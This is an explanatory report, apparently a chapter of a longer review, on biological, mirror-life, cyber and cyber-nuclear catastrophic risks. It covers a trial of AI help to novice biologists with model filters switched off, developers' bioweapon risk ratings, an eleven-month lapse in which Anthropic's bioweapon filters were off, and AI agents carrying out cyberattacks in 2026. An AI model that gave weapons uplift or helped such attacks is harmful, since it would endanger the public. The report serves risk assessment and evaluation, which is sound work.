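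Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess such threats, argued in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that American intelligence analysts paid too much attention to equipment and published science, and too little to the people and workplaces that make them useful. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, accused American officials in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) of exaggerating the danger of bioterrorism, and thought that their constant public warnings had done more than anything else to interest terrorists in it.

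Sceptics also doubt that armed groups have a motive to start a pandemic. Most want territory, recruits or concessions, and a contagious disease would kill their own supporters too. Japan's biological attacks in China in 1942 reportedly killed more than 1,700 of its own soldiers. Terrorists have mostly used guns and bombs. Tin and colleagues (2022) searched a database of about 200,000 terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019 and found 33 that involved biological agents. These attacks killed nine people in total.

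The argument about motive is strong for most groups, but one exception could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The argument about skill is limited because its evidence comes largely from state programmes that ended decades ago. Those states wanted weapons that an army could store and use predictably. A group that wanted to kill many people might accept a weapon that was less stable or predictable.

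### What happened in past programmes and attacks?

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people and grew after Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats it as an example of huge spending with disappointing results. But the programme did produce weapons, and its work included contagious diseases, which counts against the claim that nobody would want a weapon that might spread back to its own side. The best-documented deaths came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

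Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had plenty of money, members with scientific training and a leader who preached that the world was about to end. It attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s, but nobody is known to have died from them. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Sceptics see a rich and determined group that failed at biological weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, interviewed former members with several colleagues and was less reassured. Their 2011 study compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most pulls of the trigger do nothing but any one of them could kill.

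In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, and a National Academies panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence could not by itself prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a single person can carry out a deadly biological attack. But Ivins had spent his career in one of the few places where people learn the relevant skills, so the case is weak evidence about what amateurs could do.

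Together, the Soviet accident and the American letters killed about 70 people, and the cult's biological attacks apparently killed none. This supports the sceptics' view that it is hard to turn biology into a weapon. It is much weaker evidence about what a contagious pathogen would do, because anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another. The nearest precedent for a man-made pandemic is probably the influenza of 1977. Many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, because the virus was almost identical to one that had disappeared some twenty years before. It spread around the world and may have killed 700,000 people, though it was mild compared with the 1918 pandemic.

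### What might AI change?

Researchers worry that AI could increase the risk in two ways. A chatbot might guide a beginner through work that used to require an experienced colleague's help, which would increase the number of people able to make a known pathogen. AI might also help experts design a pathogen that does not exist in nature, which could make the worst possible outbreak more severe.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not think AI removes the barrier. In a podcast interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), she argued that new tools create their own problems, which take new kinds of expertise to solve.

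Brent and McKelvey (2025), researchers at the American research institute RAND, take nearly the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They warn that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They argue that AI models can put into words much of what people suppose can only be learned by doing, and that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user. Their evidence is conversations with the models, from which an expert can judge whether the advice is accurate but not whether a beginner could follow it in a laboratory.

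### A trial with 153 novices

The largest experiment so far on whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the developers' filters against dangerous requests switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stood in for the skills needed to make a virus. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

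Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before the trial, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had expected 27 percent to succeed with AI and 12 percent without it. The work was much harder for beginners than the experts had thought, even with AI. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn practical skills by watching others.

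Other results gave the sceptics less support. People with AI tended to get further before they got stuck. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. On one task that specialists had expected to require personal teaching, far more novices succeeded than predicted, even without AI.

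Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from AI. The researchers also made the work easier than it would be in real life by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work, and not asking anyone to put the separate tasks together. Success rates for a whole project would presumably be even lower, but the trial doesn't show how trained biologists or teams would perform.

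The main limitation of Hong and colleagues' study is now its age, since participants mostly used models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are several generations old. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) stated that the company's newer Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor abilities unavailable elsewhere. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The study is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but it is only weak evidence about what AI can do in late 2026.

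### How do developers rate their own models?

AI companies test new models for dangerous biological knowledge before releasing them. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone make weapons that already exist, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could do so for novel weapons. OpenAI draws a similar line between helping novices create known threats and helping experts create new ones.

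Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), a report on safety tests, places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. The company found that it differs only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and shares several weaknesses that limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic released the model with extra biological safeguards.

In June 2026 Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Such attackers probably exist, since American intelligence agencies believe several states still have offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

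In November Anthropic again decided that its newest model was below CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical or security work must apply to use Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's account of an exercise in which people worked on difficult research problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without AI help, compared with an estimated 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model's assessments of how new or important an idea was were often wrong.

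Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agreed with the decision but doubted that these tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. He also wanted Anthropic to specify what score would have crossed the threshold, which is reasonable because the company is evaluating its own model. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence for the earlier judgment on Mythos 5.1, notes that the company depends on labor-intensive tests. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* points out that Anthropic already adds protections before a model clearly crosses a threshold, and proposes formal warning levels below it.

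A correct rating does not protect anyone if the safeguards fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that ended in April 2026. WDBO, an American radio station, reported Anthropic's finding that unnamed users had tried to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. The finding is evidence that some people have the motive, but it does not show whether any of them could have succeeded.

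The trial and the ratings conflict less than they first appear to. Anthropic began applying its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, a month before the trial began, because it could no longer rule out that its models would help people develop biological weapons. The trial then found no clear benefit to novices from models of that generation, so the company's lower threshold seems to have been cautious when first applied. Its more recent concern is about people who already have training and money, and the trial included nobody like them.

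### Mirror life

Most of the dispute so far concerns diseases related to ones that already exist. In December 2024, a group of 38 prominent researchers warned about mirror organisms, which do not exist, as Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each, with left-handed building blocks for proteins and right-handed ones for DNA. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms.

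Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack them either. The researchers feared that such bacteria could infect people, animals and plants and spread unchecked through the environment. If they were right, the harm could go well beyond that of any pandemic, since it would also affect crops and wild species. One of the 38, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up.

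Nobody is close to making a mirror microbe. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that it would take ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars, which puts the danger mostly beyond the next decade. But the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. It added that further progress could lower the cost and widen the range of people who might try.

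Some scientists object that the feared consequences are theoretical, and that a mirror bacterium might struggle to find food in a world made of ordinary molecules. Others worry about losing useful research on mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce on their own and could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who works on these molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that fear of mirror organisms should not stop research on them. Before a conference in Manchester that year, Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of Mirror Life* described a split between people who wanted to abandon the goal of mirror life and people who thought well-placed restrictions would be enough.

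There is less disagreement about mirror biology than it might seem, because most of the medical benefit comes from mirror molecules and most of the danger from whole mirror organisms. Nearly a hundred experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and the scientists and ethicists there concluded that mirror organisms carried significant risks and limited benefits and should not be created. Deciding where research should stop is harder because, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some of the technologies scientists might develop along the way could be key steps towards a living mirror organism.

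No worldwide ban on mirror life exists. A statement signed at a 2025 biotechnology conference at Asilomar in California opposed creating it unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium as a precaution. In The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the British biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady said he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium immediately. Some of the original 38 wrote for Think Global Health that self-restraint by scientists would not be enough, because a determined person would be hard to stop once the technology existed. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. This would help in checking that nobody had made it, but would do little to contain bacteria that had already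 spread.

Mirror life is unusual among biological dangers because scientists who refrain from making it are not yet giving up a working product or weapon. A government or company therefore has little to lose by agreeing to a ban today, but might have more to lose in twenty years.

### Why the death toll depends on public health

The same pathogen can cause a small outbreak in one place and a disaster in another. The West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013 infected more than 10,000 people in Liberia and killed about 4,800 of them before it ended in 2016. In July 2014 an infected traveller flew from Liberia to Lagos, a Nigerian city with more people than Liberia. Health workers there, many of them from the country's polio programme, traced nearly 900 people who might have been exposed. Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths. It was fortunate to have a single known infected arrival, but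 the outbreak could have been much larger without people who knew how to trace contacts.

A moderate difference in how well a country responds can determine whether it has thousands of cases or millions. If the reproduction number, *R*, is 2 and isolation, masks and other measures prevent 60 percent of infections, *R* falls to 0.8, and an outbreak of 1,000 cases dies out after about 4,000 more. If the measures prevent only 40 percent, *R* is 1.2 and the epidemic keeps growing.

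Vaccines also reduce the death toll if they come in time. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year of use. The vaccines arrived within a year of the virus's discovery, far faster than any earlier vaccine, but millions of people died before most of the world could get them.

Laboratories and hospitals are only part of what a country needs to withstand a pandemic. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the best prepared of 195 countries, but more than a million Americans later died of Covid-19. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* compared 177 countries and territories and found that such rankings did not predict how well they handled Covid-19. Places where people had more trust in their government and in each other tended to have fewer infections, perhaps because people who trust public health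 advice are more likely to follow it.

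## Could a cyberattack by itself be a global catastrophe?

To be a global catastrophe by itself, rather than by setting off a nuclear war, a cyberattack would have to shut down services that keep people alive, across much of the world, for a long time. Cyberattacks are frequent, and a few have cost billions of dollars. People often cite these facts when they warn that a cyberattack could kill as many people as a nuclear war or a pandemic, but a crime can be common and expensive without being deadly, as credit card fraud is.

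### Why one failure could spread so far

Power companies, banks, ports and hospitals in different countries often use the same software. A flaw in a program that nearly everyone uses puts nearly everyone in danger at once. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and colleagues compared the dominance of Microsoft Windows to planting a single crop, which one blight can wipe out.

Suppose that each of 1,000 water companies has a 1 percent chance of a computer failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about ten companies are affected on a typical day, and the others can lend them staff and equipment. Now suppose that all 1,000 rely on one program, which fails one day in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same, but they all happen on the same day, when no company can spare help for the others.

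Services also depend on each other. Water companies need electricity for their pumps, power companies need communications to run the grid, and phone networks fail in a power cut once their backup batteries run out. Shops need a way to take payments, and lorry drivers need a way to buy fuel. A failure in one service can therefore stop organisations whose own computers still work. Many firms keep little in stock because it is cheaper to order goods as they need them, so shortages can appear within days.

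Repairs might be slow because every victim would need the same few specialists at once, and those specialists would need power and communications to work. If an attack broke heavy machinery rather than just erasing data, manufacturers might need a year or more to build replacements. The pessimists' case depends heavily on repairs taking this long, because a modern city can get through a day without electricity but would find a whole winter much harder.

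### The case against "cyberwar"

Sceptics of cyberwar got their slogan from *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), an article by the political scientist Thomas Rid. Rid drew on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, for the idea that an act of war must be violent, be a means to an end and have a political purpose. He argued that no known cyberattack had met all three conditions, and that what people called cyberwar was spying, sabotage or subversion, all of which are much older than computers.

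In *Cyber War Will Take Place* (2013), Stone objected that Rid tied violence too closely to killing. Bombing an empty factory is an act of war, so wrecking one with software might be too. Whether a cyberattack counts as war matters to lawyers and generals, but it doesn't settle whether one could be catastrophic, since a pandemic can be catastrophic without being a war.

Erik Gartzke, another political scientist, argued more broadly in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that people who warn of cyberwar start from what attackers could do and hardly ask what they would gain. Most of the damage would be temporary, since engineers can restore a power grid or a phone network fairly quickly. An attacker would get a lasting advantage only by sending in armed forces while the victim was still weak. Gartzke imagines the Japanese attacking Pearl Harbor in 1941 with bombs that only disabled ships for a few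 days or weeks. Japan would still have brought on a war with the United States, but would have gained much less from the attack.

Gartzke also argues that cyberattacks make poor threats. A government that proves it can break into a network shows the victim what to repair, and so may lose its way in. By contrast, other countries could do little about stealth aircraft even after they knew that the United States had them. Anonymity is also a problem for the attacker, since a victim can't give in to an unidentified enemy.

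Later research on actual attacks mostly supports this view. According to a Cato Institute summary, Jon Lindsay's study of Stuxnet, a program that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, challenges the beliefs that the internet favours weaker countries and that attack is getting easier while defence gets harder. *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, found that cyber operations between rival states rarely won concessions. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) offers a reason why attacks so often disappoint the governments that order them. Attackers want speed, heavy damage and control, but getting more of one usually means giving up some of the others.

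Lucas Kello argues that sceptics miss the real danger by relying on the traditional idea of war, because cyberattacks can do serious harm that is neither war nor peace. *Correspondence*, an exchange in the journal *International Security*, contrasts a passage making this argument with Gartzke's view.

Gartzke's argument is strong for governments that want something from their victims. It is much less reassuring about groups that want destruction for its own sake, since a politically pointless attack can still be a disaster, and it is no reassurance about accidents.

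### Four large failures

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, restoring it to everyone within about six hours. A year later, a second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had probably hoped to do lasting damage to equipment and had failed. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence for both attacks. The repairs relied on staff who could run the grid without computers, and running it that way might be harder in countries that automated their grids long ago.

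NotPetya did far more damage. This destructive program began spreading in Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and reached companies in more than 60 countries. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for this attack too. Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's container freight, reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days. Andy Greenberg reports in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) that the recovery depended on luck, because the company's only surviving copy of some essential data was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office before the program could reach it. He also reports a White House estimate that NotPetya cost $10 billion worldwide.

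On 19 July 2024 the security software company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending its customers a faulty update. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and banks, broadcasters and hospitals lost the use of computer systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines one at a time.

| Event | Reach | Time to recover | Estimated cost | Direct deaths |
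|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 electricity customers | Up to six hours for power, months for some control systems | No reliable figure | None known |
| Ukraine, 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity use | About an hour | No reliable figure | None known |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Companies in more than 60 countries | Days to months | $10 billion | None known |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 8.5 million computers | Hours to about ten days | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies | None known |

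These events suggest that a failure can spread as far as the pessimists fear, but that it doesn't last long, as the sceptics argue. The CrowdStrike update crashed fewer than 1 percent of the world's Windows computers, according to Microsoft, and still disrupted services on several continents. A deliberate attack might last longer, because CrowdStrike wanted to fix the problem and told its customers how, which an attacker would not do. Researchers have linked some deaths to cyberattacks, mostly through delayed hospital care, but far fewer than any threshold for a global catastrophe.

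NotPetya also complicates the sceptics' argument that attackers will hold back because they can't control the effects. Its makers released it despite this risk, and it spread to companies in Russia, including the oil producer Rosneft. Poor control can make an attack more dangerous to others even when it makes the attack less useful to the attacker.

Groups outside government are also starting to reach the equipment that runs factories and utilities. *From Protest to Power Plant* (Derbyshire, Selck-Paulsson and colleagues, 2025) traces this change among hacktivists, people who break into computers for a political cause. In 2022 a group that presented itself as pro-Israel attacked three Iranian steelmakers, with physical effects on their plants. It said it had warned the emergency services beforehand to prevent injuries. In 2023 a group with reported links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard disrupted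 water facilities, one of which could not supply 180 customers for two days. The paper notes that the skills for such attacks are expensive to develop without a state's support, and that hacktivists often exaggerate what they have done.

### What could the worst attack cost?

Insurers must consider cyberattacks much larger than any on record, because a single attack could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model an attack on a major payments system, and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. This is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, from a "major" one that costs $2.2 trillion to an "extreme" one that costs $16 trillion.

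The model assumes that when payments stop, many businesses that were not attacked stop too. Productivity and consumer confidence also fall. The shock is worst in the first year, and the economy recovers fully by the third. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* acknowledges that the attack would have to be extremely sophisticated, because payment companies mostly run their own software and keep different parts of the system separate. This makes the payment system nearly the opposite of the single-crop farm. Lloyd's also acknowledged that nobody had ever seen attacks of this kind, according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*.

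The probabilities Lloyd's gives deserve even more caution than its cost estimates. Lloyd's puts the chance of the major version at 3.32 percent over five years, but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event. An event that happens once in 30 years on average has a chance of about 3.3 percent *each year*, or almost 16 percent over five years. The 0.12 percent probability for the extreme version is ambiguous in the same way. Lloyd's also has a commercial interest in the subject, since more than a fifth of the world's spending on cyber insurance goes through its market.

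Whether these losses amount to a global catastrophe depends on the definition. Bostrom and Cirkovic thought a loss of $10 billion was too small and $10 trillion was large enough. NotPetya therefore falls short, the Lloyd's average lies in the range they left vague, and only the extreme version of the Lloyd's scenario clearly qualifies. All three versions of that scenario far exceed the $100 billion threshold used in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. None can be judged against a threshold based on deaths, because Lloyd's estimated lost output, not deaths.

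A deep recession kills people, especially in poor countries where families have no savings, but two events that cost the same can have very different death tolls. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the Covid-19 pandemic to cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024, somewhat less than the extreme attack in the Lloyd's model. The pandemic also killed about 15 million people in two years.

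### The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. For a while, AI seemed to help mainly defenders. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates by late September, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

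That changed within two months. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes attackers who increasingly delegate the work to machines. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the spring's daily rate, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. However, such counts give a small theft of customer records the same weight as a large one.

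On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been hitting organisations worldwide since at least October, including government and other critical infrastructure. It did not identify the attackers or say which American agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The warning came weeks after widespread computer outages in the United States. Officials blamed most of these on technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident. Large failures can happen without an attacker, as the CrowdStrike outage did.

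The British assessment is the most informative because it describes how the attacks differ from older ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's view that AI agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and the tools provided no abilities that a typical attacker lacked. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. The NCSC had earlier forecast much the same, with more attacks by 2027 on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes.

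If attackers are using methods that are "not novel", defenders already know what to do, and the rise in attacks is no evidence that anyone can now black out a continent. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want. More people who want money or secrets will mostly mean more theft and extortion. But many organisations do not follow good practice, and shared software is dangerous even without new methods. Attackers could do great harm by exploiting a known flaw in thousands of places before anyone could respond.

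The finding also describes the tools that attackers had in the autumn, many of which ran on cheap, freely available AI models that are less capable than the best ones. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it did so because two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, which had planted no flaw for them to find. This weakens the part of the sceptics' case that relies on the older argument that serious attacks need rare experts, but it doesn't affect Gartzke's question about what an attacker would gain.

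### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more from AI than defenders, at least in the short term, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Attackers lose little if an AI agent breaks something in a victim's network. Defenders who give an agent the same freedom might shut down the hospital or factory they are meant to protect. The CrowdStrike failure showed how much harm a trusted defender can do with one automatic update.

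Fixing a flaw also takes longer than finding it. A software company may release a patch within days, but every customer then has to install it, and many will want to test it first. Some industrial equipment stays in use for decades, and its operators can't easily stop it for an update.

Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers, and use them earlier. A company can search its own program for flaws before selling it, while an attacker has to wait. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were now fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the programmers who maintain the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in a month. An attacker can't use a flaw that everyone has repaired, however good its AI is.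 This autumn's attacks were also easy to detect because AI agents make so much noise, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be quieter.

British officials hope to automate more of the defence against the attacks already under way. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* describes a planned national system called Cyber Shield, and Futurescot reports a plan for some AI agents to look for weaknesses while others contain intrusions as they happen.

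Both sides may be right about different periods. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* says that AI makes attacks easier in the near term but could improve defences later. Even then, a large software company can repair its products quickly, while a small water company with old equipment and no security staff may remain exposed for years. Better average security would do little to prevent a catastrophe if the most essential organisations were the slowest to improve.

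### How long would services have to fail?

Past blackouts give a rough idea of how many people might die. In August 2003, a power failure not caused by an attack left some 50 million people in North America without electricity for up to a few days, including people in New York City. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that it caused about 90 deaths in the city, from illness as well as accidents. The world has about a thousand times as many people as New York. If everyone on Earth lost power for as long as New York did, and died at the same rate, about 90,000 people would die, which is far short of ten million.

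Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, suggests how deadly a longer failure could be. It destroyed the island's power grid and left some homes without electricity for almost a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than usual died over about the next five months, out of a population of 3.3 million. The same rate worldwide would mean more than seven million deaths. The comparison is crude, because the storm also wrecked houses and roads, while Puerto Rico received outside help that would not be available if every country were affected. Still, it suggests a worldwide failure would have to last for months rather than days to approach even the lower death thresholds.

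No known cyberattack has come close to that. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists mentions cybersecurity only as a military use of AI in its 2026 discussion of disruptive technologies, and several other expert lists of catastrophic risks omit cyberattacks. A months-long failure may still be possible, but without a precedent, the argument that one could happen rests on reasoning about how systems depend on each other.

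Attackers would have to keep services down after the first failure, while engineers worked to restore them, disconnected damaged networks and switched to manual control. They could rely on surprise only once, because targets can strengthen their defences afterwards, as Gartzke notes Estonia did after a wave of attacks in 2007. Doing lasting damage to machinery would help them, but it is much harder than causing a temporary shutdown, as the second attack on Ukraine's grid seems to show.

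After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia continued to attack Ukrainian computer networks, but it relied mainly on missiles and drones to destroy power stations. Those strikes have caused far longer blackouts than any cyberattack. War is also the most likely reason that repairs after a cyberattack would take months, because fighting keeps crews and spare parts away. In that case, the cyberattack would not have caused the catastrophe by itself.

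## How could a cyberattack lead to nuclear war?

Even a cyberattack that did little damage itself could help to start a nuclear war if it convinced a government that a nuclear attack had begun or that its own weapons would soon be useless. A ten-minute computer outage, which a bank can get through, could take up most of the time available for a decision if it hit a missile-warning centre during a crisis.

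Researchers have written more about this link than about any other between the three threats, and most conclude that cyberattacks make nuclear war more likely. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, thinks too much of this work relies on untested assumptions about what hackers can do and how leaders would react (*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, 2026).

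### Why states fear losing command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state needs to detect an attack, decide on a response and order it. Warnings have to reach the leader within minutes, crews must be able to check that an order is genuine, and nobody but the leader should be able to give one.

A government that can't send launch orders can't retaliate with its missiles. An enemy that could block those orders, even briefly, might hope to strike first and suffer much less in return. Governments worried about threats to their nuclear forces long before they had digital networks. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that American officials feared what Japanese air defences might do to their nuclear force before they had tested a bomb. Computers gave governments a new worry. The 1983 film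 *WarGames*, in which a teenager accidentally hacks into an American nuclear command system, led President Reagan to order a study of whether such systems were vulnerable.

James Acton, who works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks nuclear networks are almost certainly among the most secure in the world, though no network can be perfectly secure. He also doubts that a cyberattack could permanently disable a country's nuclear forces. States probably have several separate ways to send orders, and given time they could improvise others that need no electronics, so an attacker could expect to cause a delay at most. The danger therefore depends more on what leaders would believe about a cyberattack than on what it would actually do.

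### False warnings

Computer faults have twice shown American officers an attack that was not happening. On 9 November 1979, data from a test got into the live warning computers, and screens at the warning centre in Colorado and at other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes took off, missile crews received a preliminary warning, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and concluded within about six minutes that the attack was not real.

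On 3 June 1980, screens at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles kept changing without any pattern, and the screens at different command posts disagreed. Officers checked the sensors, which had detected no missiles. The same fault returned three days later, and engineers traced it to a computer chip worth less than a dollar. The equipment constantly sent messages that normally reported zero missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

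During one of these alarms (accounts differ about which), an aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski was about to phone Carter when the aide called again to say the other warning systems showed nothing.

No attacker caused either alarm, but a cyberattack could produce a similar false warning, whether or not the attacker meant it to. For that to lead to nuclear war, a leader would have to believe the warning, expect to lose the missiles by waiting, and order a launch before anyone discovered the warning was false. In both years, people discovered the mistake because they could compare the screens with data directly from the sensors.

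An alarm is more dangerous in a crisis because leaders have more reason to believe it, and fear of hackers could lead them to discount evidence that it is false. To illustrate this with invented figures, suppose that a false alarm occurs on one day in 10,000 and that a real attack would always set off the alarm. On a calm day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm means a real attack about 1 percent of the time. In a crisis so severe that the chance is one in 1,000, the same alarm means a real attack about 91 percent of the time. Now suppose that a separate radar, which would miss a real attack only one time in 100, detects nothing. The probability of an attack falls to about 9 percent, and a sensible leader would wait. But a leader who suspects, even wrongly, that hackers have tampered with the radar might think it would miss a real attack half the time, and would then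 put the probability at about 83 percent.

Suspicion of hacking can also make nuclear war less likely, because it gives a leader a reason to doubt an alarm. Schneider finds that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear alarms, especially when they suspected a computer weakness, although the evidence comes from war games and a small number of real cases. If a missile warning is false, a leader who can bear to wait half an hour will find out, because no missiles will arrive.

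### Doubt about one's own weapons

A government that suspects hackers have disabled its nuclear forces may not find out for a long time whether it is right, because a sophisticated cyberattack could stay hidden until an order to launch failed. Acton argues that a government could therefore rationally suspect an attack without any sign of one, simply because it knows its enemy is skilled. If an old component broke during a crisis, its operators might blame sabotage, particularly if the failure would otherwise be their fault.

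The leader might then believe that the weapons work today but may not tomorrow, and that the enemy plans to strike while they are disabled. This creates the same pressure to use the weapons or lose them that Posen described in conventional wars. Acton thinks that a leader who gave in to it would be more likely to order a limited nuclear strike, meant to terrify the enemy into backing down, than to try to destroy all the enemy's weapons. A less desperate leader might make nuclear threats or move mobile missiles out of their bases. The other side could read either step as preparation for war.

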